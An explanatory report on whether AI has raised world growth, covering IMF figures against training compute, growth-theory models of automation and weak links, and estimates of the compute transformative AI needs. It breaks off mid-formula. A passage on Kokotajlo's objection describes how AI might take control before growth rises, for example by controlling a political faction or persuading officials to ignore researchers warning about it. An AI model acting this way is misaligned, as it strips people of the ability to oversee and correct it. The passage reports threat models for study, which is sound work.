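In the IMF's recent figures, the world economy as a whole grew fastest in 2021, at 6.7%. This was also a recovery. Output had fallen 2.7% in 2020, so growth over the two years averaged less than 2% a year.

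### World growth and training compute since 2020

The table compares world growth with the largest known training run among models released each year. The growth rates for 2025 and 2026 come from the IMF's October forecast, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The earlier rates come from the April tables.

| Year | World growth | World output (2019 = 100) | Largest known run | Training compute (FLOP) |
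|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | 97 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 104 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 9 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 108 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 111 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 115 | Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 119 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 3.1% (forecast) | 123 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ |

Most of the compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Those for 2021 and 2022 are calculated at six operations per parameter per token, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG, and 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for PaLM. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, as cited in Parekh (2026), *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. Epoch AI's list still had Grok 4 as the largest known run, and Epoch AI warns that this estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI.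 An error of a factor of two or three would make little difference to the comparison.

The compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and more than 3,000-fold by 2026 if the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right. World output rose 23% between 2019 and 2026, an average of 3.0% a year, the same as the average since 1900.

Epoch AI gives a larger increase in training compute since 2020, about 10,000-fold, because it follows the trend among the five largest models instead of the single largest. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so a comparison that starts from it understates the trend.

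Training compute has also grown at a fairly constant percentage rate. In 2024 Epoch AI checked this by projecting forward from GPT-3 at four- or fivefold growth a year. The projection for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The projection for December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out, was 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. Extending the same calculation to July 2025 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and Grok 4's training compute falls within that range.

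The training compute record did not rise smoothly. No known model of 2024 used more compute than Gemini Ultra. Then in February 2025 Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, at about nine times the previous record. The world economy grew 3.4% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025.

The largest training run is also an imperfect guide to how good the available AI is. According to a company statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later training stages. Vladimir Nesov replied there that, because the statement says "most", Anthropic's very largest models could have used more. Even so, models trained with far less compute than the record were among the best in the world.

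### Building AI and using it

AI can raise measured output in two ways. Building data centres counts as investment in that year's output, even if the machines are never put to good use. Using AI raises measured output only if it helps people produce more or better goods and services for sale.

The IMF's October 2026 report describes AI investment as a boost to demand and leaves open whether this will turn into a boost to supply through higher productivity, according to Hou (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva called faster investment in AI infrastructure a key factor keeping world growth near 3%.

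Steady total growth can therefore hide a real effect. In 2026, war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel and reduced growth, while AI investment raised it. Khaleej Times reports that the IMF cut its forecasts for 47% of economies between April and October. Growth also became more concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95% of it, down from 54 in the April forecast.

The clearest gains have gone to countries that sell the hardware. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew 1.1% in 2023, 5.3% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2025. The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for South Korea, a major producer of memory chips, from 1.9% in April to 3.3% in October. The United States, where most of the record training runs took place, grew 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.3% for 2026.

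One reason for the weak American figures is that much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of it goes on imported chips, the project adds only $40 to American output. The other $60 counts towards the output of the exporting countries, so GWP includes the whole $100.

Construction alone could hardly produce a transformative growth rate, because investment adds to growth only when it rises. If spending on data centres reached 2% of world output and stayed there, output would be higher than without it, but the spending would no longer add to the growth rate. To add 27 percentage points to growth in a single year, AI investment would have to increase by 27% of GWP. The IMF worries that investors could instead cut their spending sharply if they lost faith in AI's profitability.

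### Too little capability or too little use

Using AI has not visibly raised world growth. The models may not yet be able to do enough of the work in the economy, or firms may not yet be using them enough. Much larger training runs may still be needed if the models aren't capable enough, but if the problem is too little use, someone may already have trained a model good enough to transform the economy.

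AI has become more capable. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, models without this feature gained 6 points a year. World economic growth did not speed up with the index. This is evidence against growth closely following test scores, but growth could still speed up once AI passes a threshold of capability. The growth argument concerns AI that can do nearly everything, and an AI that does excellent work on a computer still leaves building, nursing and cleaning to people.

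The case for slow adoption starts with how new the models are. Gemini Ultra is three years old and Grok 4 less than a year and a half, whereas electrification took 70 years. A one-gigawatt data centre alone takes about two years to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity for using models is therefore growing more slowly than the largest training runs have.

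Laws could delay adoption for much longer. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will stop AI from bringing new methods into fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI might then exist for years without making most people richer, and more training compute would not change that.

A high price can also keep a capable AI from being widely used. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and uses them to train a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of human-equivalent thought, so it can replace very few workers. In this scenario, the very large training run produces the necessary ability, but rapid growth cannot begin until the price falls.

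According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slower rate, a model that costs $10,000 an hour to run would cost about $14 an hour after three years. At the faster rate, it would cost about $11 after one. If these rates continued, price alone might delay growth by a few years at most. Longer delays would have to come from factories, robots, laws and habits.

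If adoption were the only obstacle, it should be weaker in some places than in others, because about two hundred countries differ in their laws and industries. One small, permissive economy could also reach the threshold more easily than the whole world could. Guyana's growth shows that national output can rise very quickly when a suitable opportunity arrives, but no country has yet had a comparable boom from using AI. This suggests that capability is still part of the problem, at least for physical work, although a shortage of chips or robots could also explain it, since that would hold every country back at once.

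### What GWP leaves out

The remaining explanation is that AI is already changing the economy in ways that GWP does not record. Many AI services are free, so official statistics mostly miss their benefits. But to hide a transformative growth rate, the statistics would have to miss about 27 percentage points of growth. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, so that would mean about $32 trillion in unrecorded benefits appearing within a single year, roughly the annual output of the United States.

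Korinek thinks AI could take off in the future while GWP stays nearly flat. GWP counts final goods, which are what people consume and the equipment they invest in. Building a server farm counts as investment, but the electricity and maintenance that an AI then uses are intermediate goods, inputs to something else, and add nothing to GWP by themselves. If AI systems used more and more energy and drove up its price, people could afford less of it, and real output as measured for human purposes might even fall.

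Korinek illustrates this with two islands. People on one island sell oil to AIs on the other and buy AI services that improve every year. The AI island's technology doubles annually. On the human island, AI services are only a small part of what people buy, and higher energy prices cancel some of the gain. A statistician on the human island would record modest growth while the AI economy nearly doubled each year.

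The effect of AI services on measured growth depends on their share of spending. If they make up 2% of spending, and their quantity doubles in a year while their price halves, they add about one and a half percentage points to growth. To produce 30% growth at the same rates, with all other output unchanged, they would need to make up about 38% of spending. A product can improve very quickly and hardly affect GWP if people soon have all they want of it, because its share of spending then shrinks as its price falls.

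Investment limits this argument. In the standard case for explosive growth, people use output to build more chips, data centres and robots, which then produce more output. GWP includes those machines as capital goods even if no person ever enjoys what they make, so an AI economy that expanded mainly by building equipment would show up in the figures. Korinek's flat GWP is more likely if the AIs spend most of their resources on energy and upkeep, or if the statistics leave out the equipment they build for themselves.

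### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo's main complaint about GWP is that it may change too late to be useful. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays.

Kokotajlo describes several ways the loss could come first. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than people in many jobs, while controlling a political faction might take only one very capable system costing a million dollars a day. An AI might not have to take power if it could persuade officials to ignore the few researchers warning about it. Rival powers might also keep their best systems secret, so that technology capable of raising growth never reached the market.

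Kokotajlo also draws a historical parallel with European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, before the great rise in world growth. The parallel depends on when growth began to speed up, and one reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it had already begun by then. According to the reply's figures, population growth doubled from 0.09% to 0.18% a year in the period ending in 1700 and reached 0.41% in the period ending in 1820. Roodman's output series gives Kokotajlo more support, since growth hardly changed between 1000 and 1700 and nearly tripled afterwards. The estimates for both population and output are rough.

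Paul Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before any point of no return. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano argues that companies will develop and sell AI products much faster than they did earlier technologies, so each generation will affect the economy before a much better one replaces it. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but was not persuaded. However, he conceded in the forum discussion that output in the leading countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth would presumably speed up there first.

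The objection does not affect what 30% growth would require, because that question is about output rather than danger. But it weakens a common inference from steady growth to slow progress in AI. In 2020 people told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should also give close to a 50% chance to world growth of 8% by 2025. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%. Anyone who accepted that reasoning should now expect transformative AI later, but the figure is much weaker evidence for those who agreed with Kokotajlo.

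In one of his scenarios, deployment takes years while research continues to speed up, and GWP growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%. Growth would then look steady until the jump, so people could not use it to predict one.

### Extrapolating from steady growth

The record since 2020 excludes the claim that a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is sufficient to bring 30% world growth within about a year. Grok 4, which was trained at about that scale, came out in July 2025, and the IMF expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026. The same run might still prove large enough if the growth comes after a longer delay.

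The record is far less informative about how much compute would be enough. If AI now adds half a percentage point to world growth, nobody could be sure of detecting it, because annual growth has varied between 3.1% and 3.8% since 2022. For growth to reach 30%, AI's contribution would have to be about 27 points, or 54 times as large.

If AI's contribution to growth rises in proportion to the compute in the largest training run, a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough for transformative growth. If it rises with the square root of compute, the run would have to be about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to growth, the half percentage point gained since GPT-3 implies that more than 170 further tenfold increases would be needed, which is physically impossible. Growth figures since 2020 are not enough to tell which of these relationships holds, or whether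 growth would instead jump suddenly once AI can do almost all work.

Korinek suggests tracking how easily machines can replace workers across the whole economy, because that would have to change before growth took off. When he reviewed Davidson's draft, he found no clear sign in the data that replacing workers with machines had become easier over the past two centuries.

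## How AI labour could raise growth tenfold, according to growth theory

Growth models describe how an economy turns inputs into output, and how people use part of that output to increase the inputs. The usual inputs are labour, technology and capital (machines and buildings). An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it, and growth speeds up when enough of the inputs are accumulable. Labour was accumulable for most of history but no longer is. AI that does people's work could make it accumulable again, because a firm can spend its profits on more chips but cannot increase the number of people.

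### The ideas feedback loop

Roodman gives a worked example with four inputs: labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If they also double technology, each copy produces twice as much, and output rises to four units a year.

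The economy now invests four times as much as before. Each input grew by one unit in the first generation, so it grows by four in the next, from 2 to 6. Three times as much labour, capital and skill, used with technology three times as good, produces nine times the output, raising it from 4 to 36. By the same rule, each input would reach 42 a generation later. Output would then reach 1,764, a 49-fold increase, compared with ninefold in the second generation and fourfold in the first.

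If technology stayed at one unit, output would only double in each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. Improving technology makes growth faster than this because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can copy the first one's designs. Doubling the machines and workers therefore doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it, which economists call increasing returns.

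Davidson describes the historical version as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Kremer's explanation of population growth relies on the same loop.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, leaves this loop out. It assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that nothing else in the model affects, and this keeps the whole economy growing steadily. Roodman points out that Solow in effect built steady growth into the model.

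### How falling birth rates broke the loop

From about 1880, birth rates in developed countries fell even though incomes were rising, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital could still accumulate, but each extra machine adds less output if the number of people using machines stays the same. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but once everybody has one, any extra laptops sit unused.

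Growth after 1880 came instead from a rising number of researchers, who made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Economists call models of this kind semi-endogenous, and Davidson thinks they are about 75% likely to explain the recent period. These models allow for explosive growth with AI, but without it they imply that growth will slow toward stagnation during this century as population growth slows.

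The loop might have broken for another reason, such as a sharp fall in the returns to research during the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output, even with ideas becoming harder to find at the rate they did. This supports the birth-rate explanation, but only to the extent that the models are right.

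### AI as accumulable labour

Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots. Firms can use output to build more robots, so the old loop starts again with robots in place of people.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two equations. The first gives output:

Y = A·K^β

Here A is technology and K is the stock of everything accumulable, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K, so that doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. The other equation gives the growth rate of technology:

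growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

I is research spending. A larger φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how much faster technology advances when research spending rises.

Suppose that K and research spending both grow at a rate g. Technology can grow steadily only if I^λ rises as fast as A^φ, which means that technology grows at (λ/φ)·g. Output then grows at (λ/φ + β)·g. If the sum in brackets is exactly 1, output keeps pace with the inputs and growth is steady. If it is greater than 1, output grows faster than the inputs, which lets people invest more, and growth accelerates. The condition for increasing returns is therefore

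λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, so growth accelerates only if β is above 0.68. Capital earns about a third of income today, which puts β at about 0.33 and the sum of the two at 0.65, too low for acceleration. If AI could do all human work, β would rise towards 1 and the sum towards 1.32. Growth would accelerate even if β fell well short of 1.

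### The price of an AI worker

Increasing returns make growth accelerate, but they do not tell us when it would pass 30%. That depends on how cheaply firms can add AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu examine this in a model with no technical progress at all, where people and AIs together make up the labour force and investment goes into AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is no more than

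$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

An economy that invests 20% of its output could pay up to about $15,000 per AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would also cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and the assumption that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. These figures cover only chips and electricity. A robot able to do physical work would cost more, since an industrial spot-welding robot already costs around $100,000.

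In this model, growth rises about fivefold when cheaper computing cuts the cost of an AI worker tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu cite hardware prices halving every two and a half years. At that rate, prices would fall tenfold in about eight years.

A technical note by Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has a simpler formula for an economy in which machines do everything:

growth = (share of output invested) × q − depreciation

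The quantity q is the output that a dollar of machines produces in a year, which is $0.50 in the note's example. If the economy invests 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, it grows by 5% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need a q of $1.75. Full automation is therefore not enough for transformative growth if the machines are expensive.

In 2001 Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers gradually take over most jobs. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, output in that model grows 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads. Afterwards, its growth rate approaches the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson took to be 40% a year. If a million dollars buys computers that do the work of 100 people this year, it buys the work of 140 next year, and once computers do nearly all the work, output has to grow at about the same rate. If computing prices instead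 halved every two and a half years, the rate would be 32%, barely above the threshold.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; current version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) reviews many models of this type. Trammell and Korinek add that machines able to do all work will eventually become profitable even if they never get cheaper, because wages keep rising. If wages rise by 2% a year, though, a machine that costs ten times as much as a worker will take about 116 years to become competitive.

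All these calculations depend on the number of AI workers, which equals the available inference compute divided by the compute each worker needs. On the brain estimate above, 100 million AI workers would use 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would add 0.3% to the first year's compute use, and a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would add a third. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

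Training compute affects growth differently, by helping determine which tasks an AI can do and how much inference compute it needs to do them.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even if AI does most tasks superbly, the few that remain might limit total output. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, illustrates this with farming. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine. But such progress mainly made corn cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has also grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet total output has not accelerated. As the things we produce well become cheap, most spending goes to things we still produce slowly, such as medical care and repairs.

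The usual mathematical form of this objection treats output as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of each task that the economy performs. When ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and a more negative ρ means that plenty of one task makes up less well for a shortage of another. Let x be 1 for every task at the start, so that output is also 1. Then suppose AI makes a share s of the tasks free, so that their x grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, x^ρ falls to zero for those tasks. The average over all tasks is now 1 − s, and output has risen to

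(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

With s = 0.3 and ρ = −0.65, this is about 1.7 times the original output. The formula holds the input to the remaining tasks fixed. If the people and machines that AI replaces move to those tasks, each task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much input, and output rises to about 2.5 times the original.

These gains happen once. Spread over ten years, they would add 5.6% or 9.5% a year to growth. To match a decade of 30% growth with the same ρ, AI would have to make 64% of all tasks free within that decade if the displaced workers moved, or 82% if they did not.

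Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about how large such gains would be. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson answered that income would quadruple with a standard ρ of −0.5. Jones's figure implies a ρ of about −1.7. Neither calculation accounts for the displaced workers.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a case in which AI does half of all paid work, which amounts to a third of the economy, at no cost. With the paper's preferred value of about −2.3 for ρ, output would rise by less than 20%. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, and making all of it free would raise output by less than 1%.

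| Tasks that AI makes free | ρ | Output if displaced workers do not move | Output if they move | Years of 30% growth, if they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.65 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 |
| 33% | −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 |
| 50% | −1.7 (implied by Benjamin Jones) | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 (Davidson) | 4 times | 8 times | 7.9 |
| 90% | −1 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 10 times | 100 times | 17.6 |
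| 95% | −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 3.6 times | 72 times | 16.3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from ρ, which nobody can observe directly. Erdil and Besiroglu infer a range of −1.2 to −0.14 from studies of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers. They think ρ would have to be below about −2 to prevent very large gains, and Jones and Tonetti's value is below that. Jones and Tonetti don't rely on those studies because, when machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do. This can make machines and workers look easy to substitute even when one task can't easily substitute for another.

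The gains also depend heavily on whether displaced workers can move to other jobs. The higher figures come from assuming that anyone can do any job, so that a programmer who loses work to AI is soon as useful as an experienced nurse or electrician. The lower figures come from assuming that the programmer does no work at all. The actual gains would presumably fall somewhere in between, and closer to the higher figures once people have had years to retrain.

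In either case, automating the last tasks raises output the most. If ρ is −1 and workers can move between tasks, making the first 10% of tasks free raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce little extra growth for a long time and then a great deal.

Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that treating AI work as free exaggerates the gains. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold even with every task automated.

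### Benjamin Jones's other doubts

Benjamin Jones doubts that having more machines would help with many of the things people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make the traffic worse. Faster travel requires a new invention, and inventions often require experiments. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for people to build it. Airlines and pilots would also resist technology that made their planes and skills worthless.

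Davidson replied that output could rise a long way without new kinds of goods. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people spent more than $1 million. Giving everyone that much would multiply output by 100, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones objected that this is a different problem, since poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, which AI would not obviously fix. Davidson thought AI could at least supply the skills that poor countries lack, since skilled people who move there usually earn high salaries.

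Davidson argued that explosive growth would need political permission in only one region. If that region's economy grew explosively, others would copy it or it would come to dominate world output. Jones still found 30% growth very unlikely, but thought a limited period of it, such as a decade, was more plausible than a century of it.

### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output weak links. Their calculation starts from a measurement of past automation, whereas most calculations in this debate are thought experiments. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. On these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

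From this they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Growth came mainly from moving work from people, who hardly get better at it, to machines, which keep improving. The 3.6-point figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation went. If the true pace was half that, the minimum falls to 0.1 points a year.

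Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where higher output funds more research and research speeds up automation. The March 2026 version has two main cases. In the first, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have across American business, and growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

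The faster case already overestimates growth. Its growth rate starts at 4.2% in 2020, but output per person in advanced economies has recently grown at less than half that rate.

The slower case is less pessimistic than it looks, because growth keeps rising towards a long-run rate of 19% a year. That rate depends on a single number, Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and automation. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

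Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, 1% a year in the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95. A value of 0.90 would give 9% growth and a value of 0.97 would give 32%, so a small error in Φ decides whether the economy ever passes the threshold. The approach is extremely slow in any case.

In both cases, growth eventually falls if people must always do some essential tasks. Suppose AI never learns 5% of tasks, such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Making all other tasks free multiplies output by 3.6 if the displaced workers do not move into the remaining tasks. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

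In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He reaches this view while accepting that AI's abilities will continue to grow very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues set out three scenarios for the period to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

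### Replies to the weak-links model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it fits AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, but real firms would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. AI may also change how research itself works, so numbers based on the past 40 years or more might no longer apply.

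Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that investment can increase. This alone may change less than it seems to, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at any task they do well enough, and a digital worker is in effect such a machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only if AI became good at the remaining tasks faster than past machines became good at theirs.

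Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti on the same issue. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to consider. The disagreement therefore seems to be largely about AI's future abilities, which growth theory takes as given.

### Land, energy and construction

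Even an economy without human workers would need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek give a formula for growth when natural resources are fixed and everything else is accumulable:

growth = (growth of technology) / (share of income that goes to fixed inputs)

Labour, which earns about two-thirds of income, is the main fixed input today, so technical progress of 1.33% a year produces growth of 2%. If AI replaced labour and the only fixed input were natural resources, earning 5% of income, the same technical progress would produce growth of about 27%. Resources would keep growth from rising without limit, but growth would still be more than ten times today's rate. This calculation assumes that the resource share stays at 5%, although it would rise if resources became a serious bottleneck.

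Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold with no improvement in efficiency. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that limit in less than 18 years. They also consider how quickly people and machines could build factories and equipment, and see no strong reason to doubt that, with AI's help, the world could grow at twice China's best rate.

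### What growth theory implies about FLOP

None of these models contains a minimum size for a training run. They require AI to take over a very wide range of tasks, or to keep taking over new ones, since automating a fixed set gives only a temporary boost to growth. Davidson includes tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use. The models also require chips and other machines to be plentiful and cheap enough for the number of AI workers to grow quickly.

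The compute needed for training could still affect the speed of growth, because some tasks may require much larger training runs than others. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a ten-thousandfold increase in world output from full automation. Output would grow by only 12% a year if that increase took 80 years, and by 30% a year if it took about 35. The largest gap they find in earlier work between the training compute at which AI first visibly affects the economy and the compute needed for full automation is ten orders of magnitude. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow by that much in about 14 years, and better algorithms would shorten the time.

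This calculation uses the ratio between the compute needed for the easiest and hardest tasks, so it gives the same answer whether the hardest takes 10²⁸ FLOP or 10³⁶. GATE, a simulation model from Epoch AI, requires an actual FLOP figure because it connects training compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. Growth theory cannot supply that figure, because an AI model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would raise growth just as much as one trained with 10³² if it could do the same tasks at the same running cost.

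## Estimates of the training compute that transformative AI needs

Nobody has trained an AI that could transform the economy, so forecasters have to estimate the computation required from things they can measure. Some start from the human brain and estimate how much computation it would take to produce something similar. Others use scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they grow, and extrapolate to the point where a model's output would pass for an expert's. Both methods give ranges more than ten orders of magnitude wide.

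### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train one transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The main calculation is

training FLOP = F × H × number of training examples

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the amount of activity that would take a person one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds before the trainer can tell whether the model has done well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company might get it only after years.

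Cotra assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and 10¹⁶ for the model, reasoning that our designs are less refined than nature's. To convert this into a number of parameters, Cotra uses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model would have to run up to about ten times a second to match human speech and reactions. The result is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

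Larger models need more data. Cotra estimates from existing models that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 examples. Here that is 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra's own median for short horizons is lower, at 10³¹, because it comes from combining whole probability distributions rather than multiplying their middle values.

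The horizon is the most uncertain of these quantities. Cotra's argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Animals evolved the ability to learn quickly through selection over whole generations, so training a model to learn that way might take episodes lasting months or years of subjective time.

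However, people can score a model's individual steps without waiting for the final result, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Suppose 80% of training goes to one-second tasks, 80% of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

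Cotra divided the possible horizons into three bands and added three other anchors, each with a probability of being about right.

| Hypothesis | Assumption | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
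| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the whole of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for its first billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, mainly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. The result still implies a substantial chance that a company could have trained transformative AI by 2020 for a modest sum, and Cotra thinks some company would then have done it. Cotra therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and discounts values up to 10²⁷, which moves the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. Cotra also gives these values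 low probability because the change would be so abrupt, with world growth going from 3% to 30% and nothing in between.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals together perform per second. Most of those animals were tiny, so the estimate assumes 10²¹ creatures with the nervous system of a nematode worm, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra thinks it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, because AI already matches some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, after far less computation than evolution used.

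### Epoch's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimate training compute without using the brain as a reference. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from another expert's, the model must be about as competent. But a model can be competent without its work resembling a human's, as when a program plays Go superbly in a style no human would use. The method therefore gives a rough upper limit on the compute required.

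It relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

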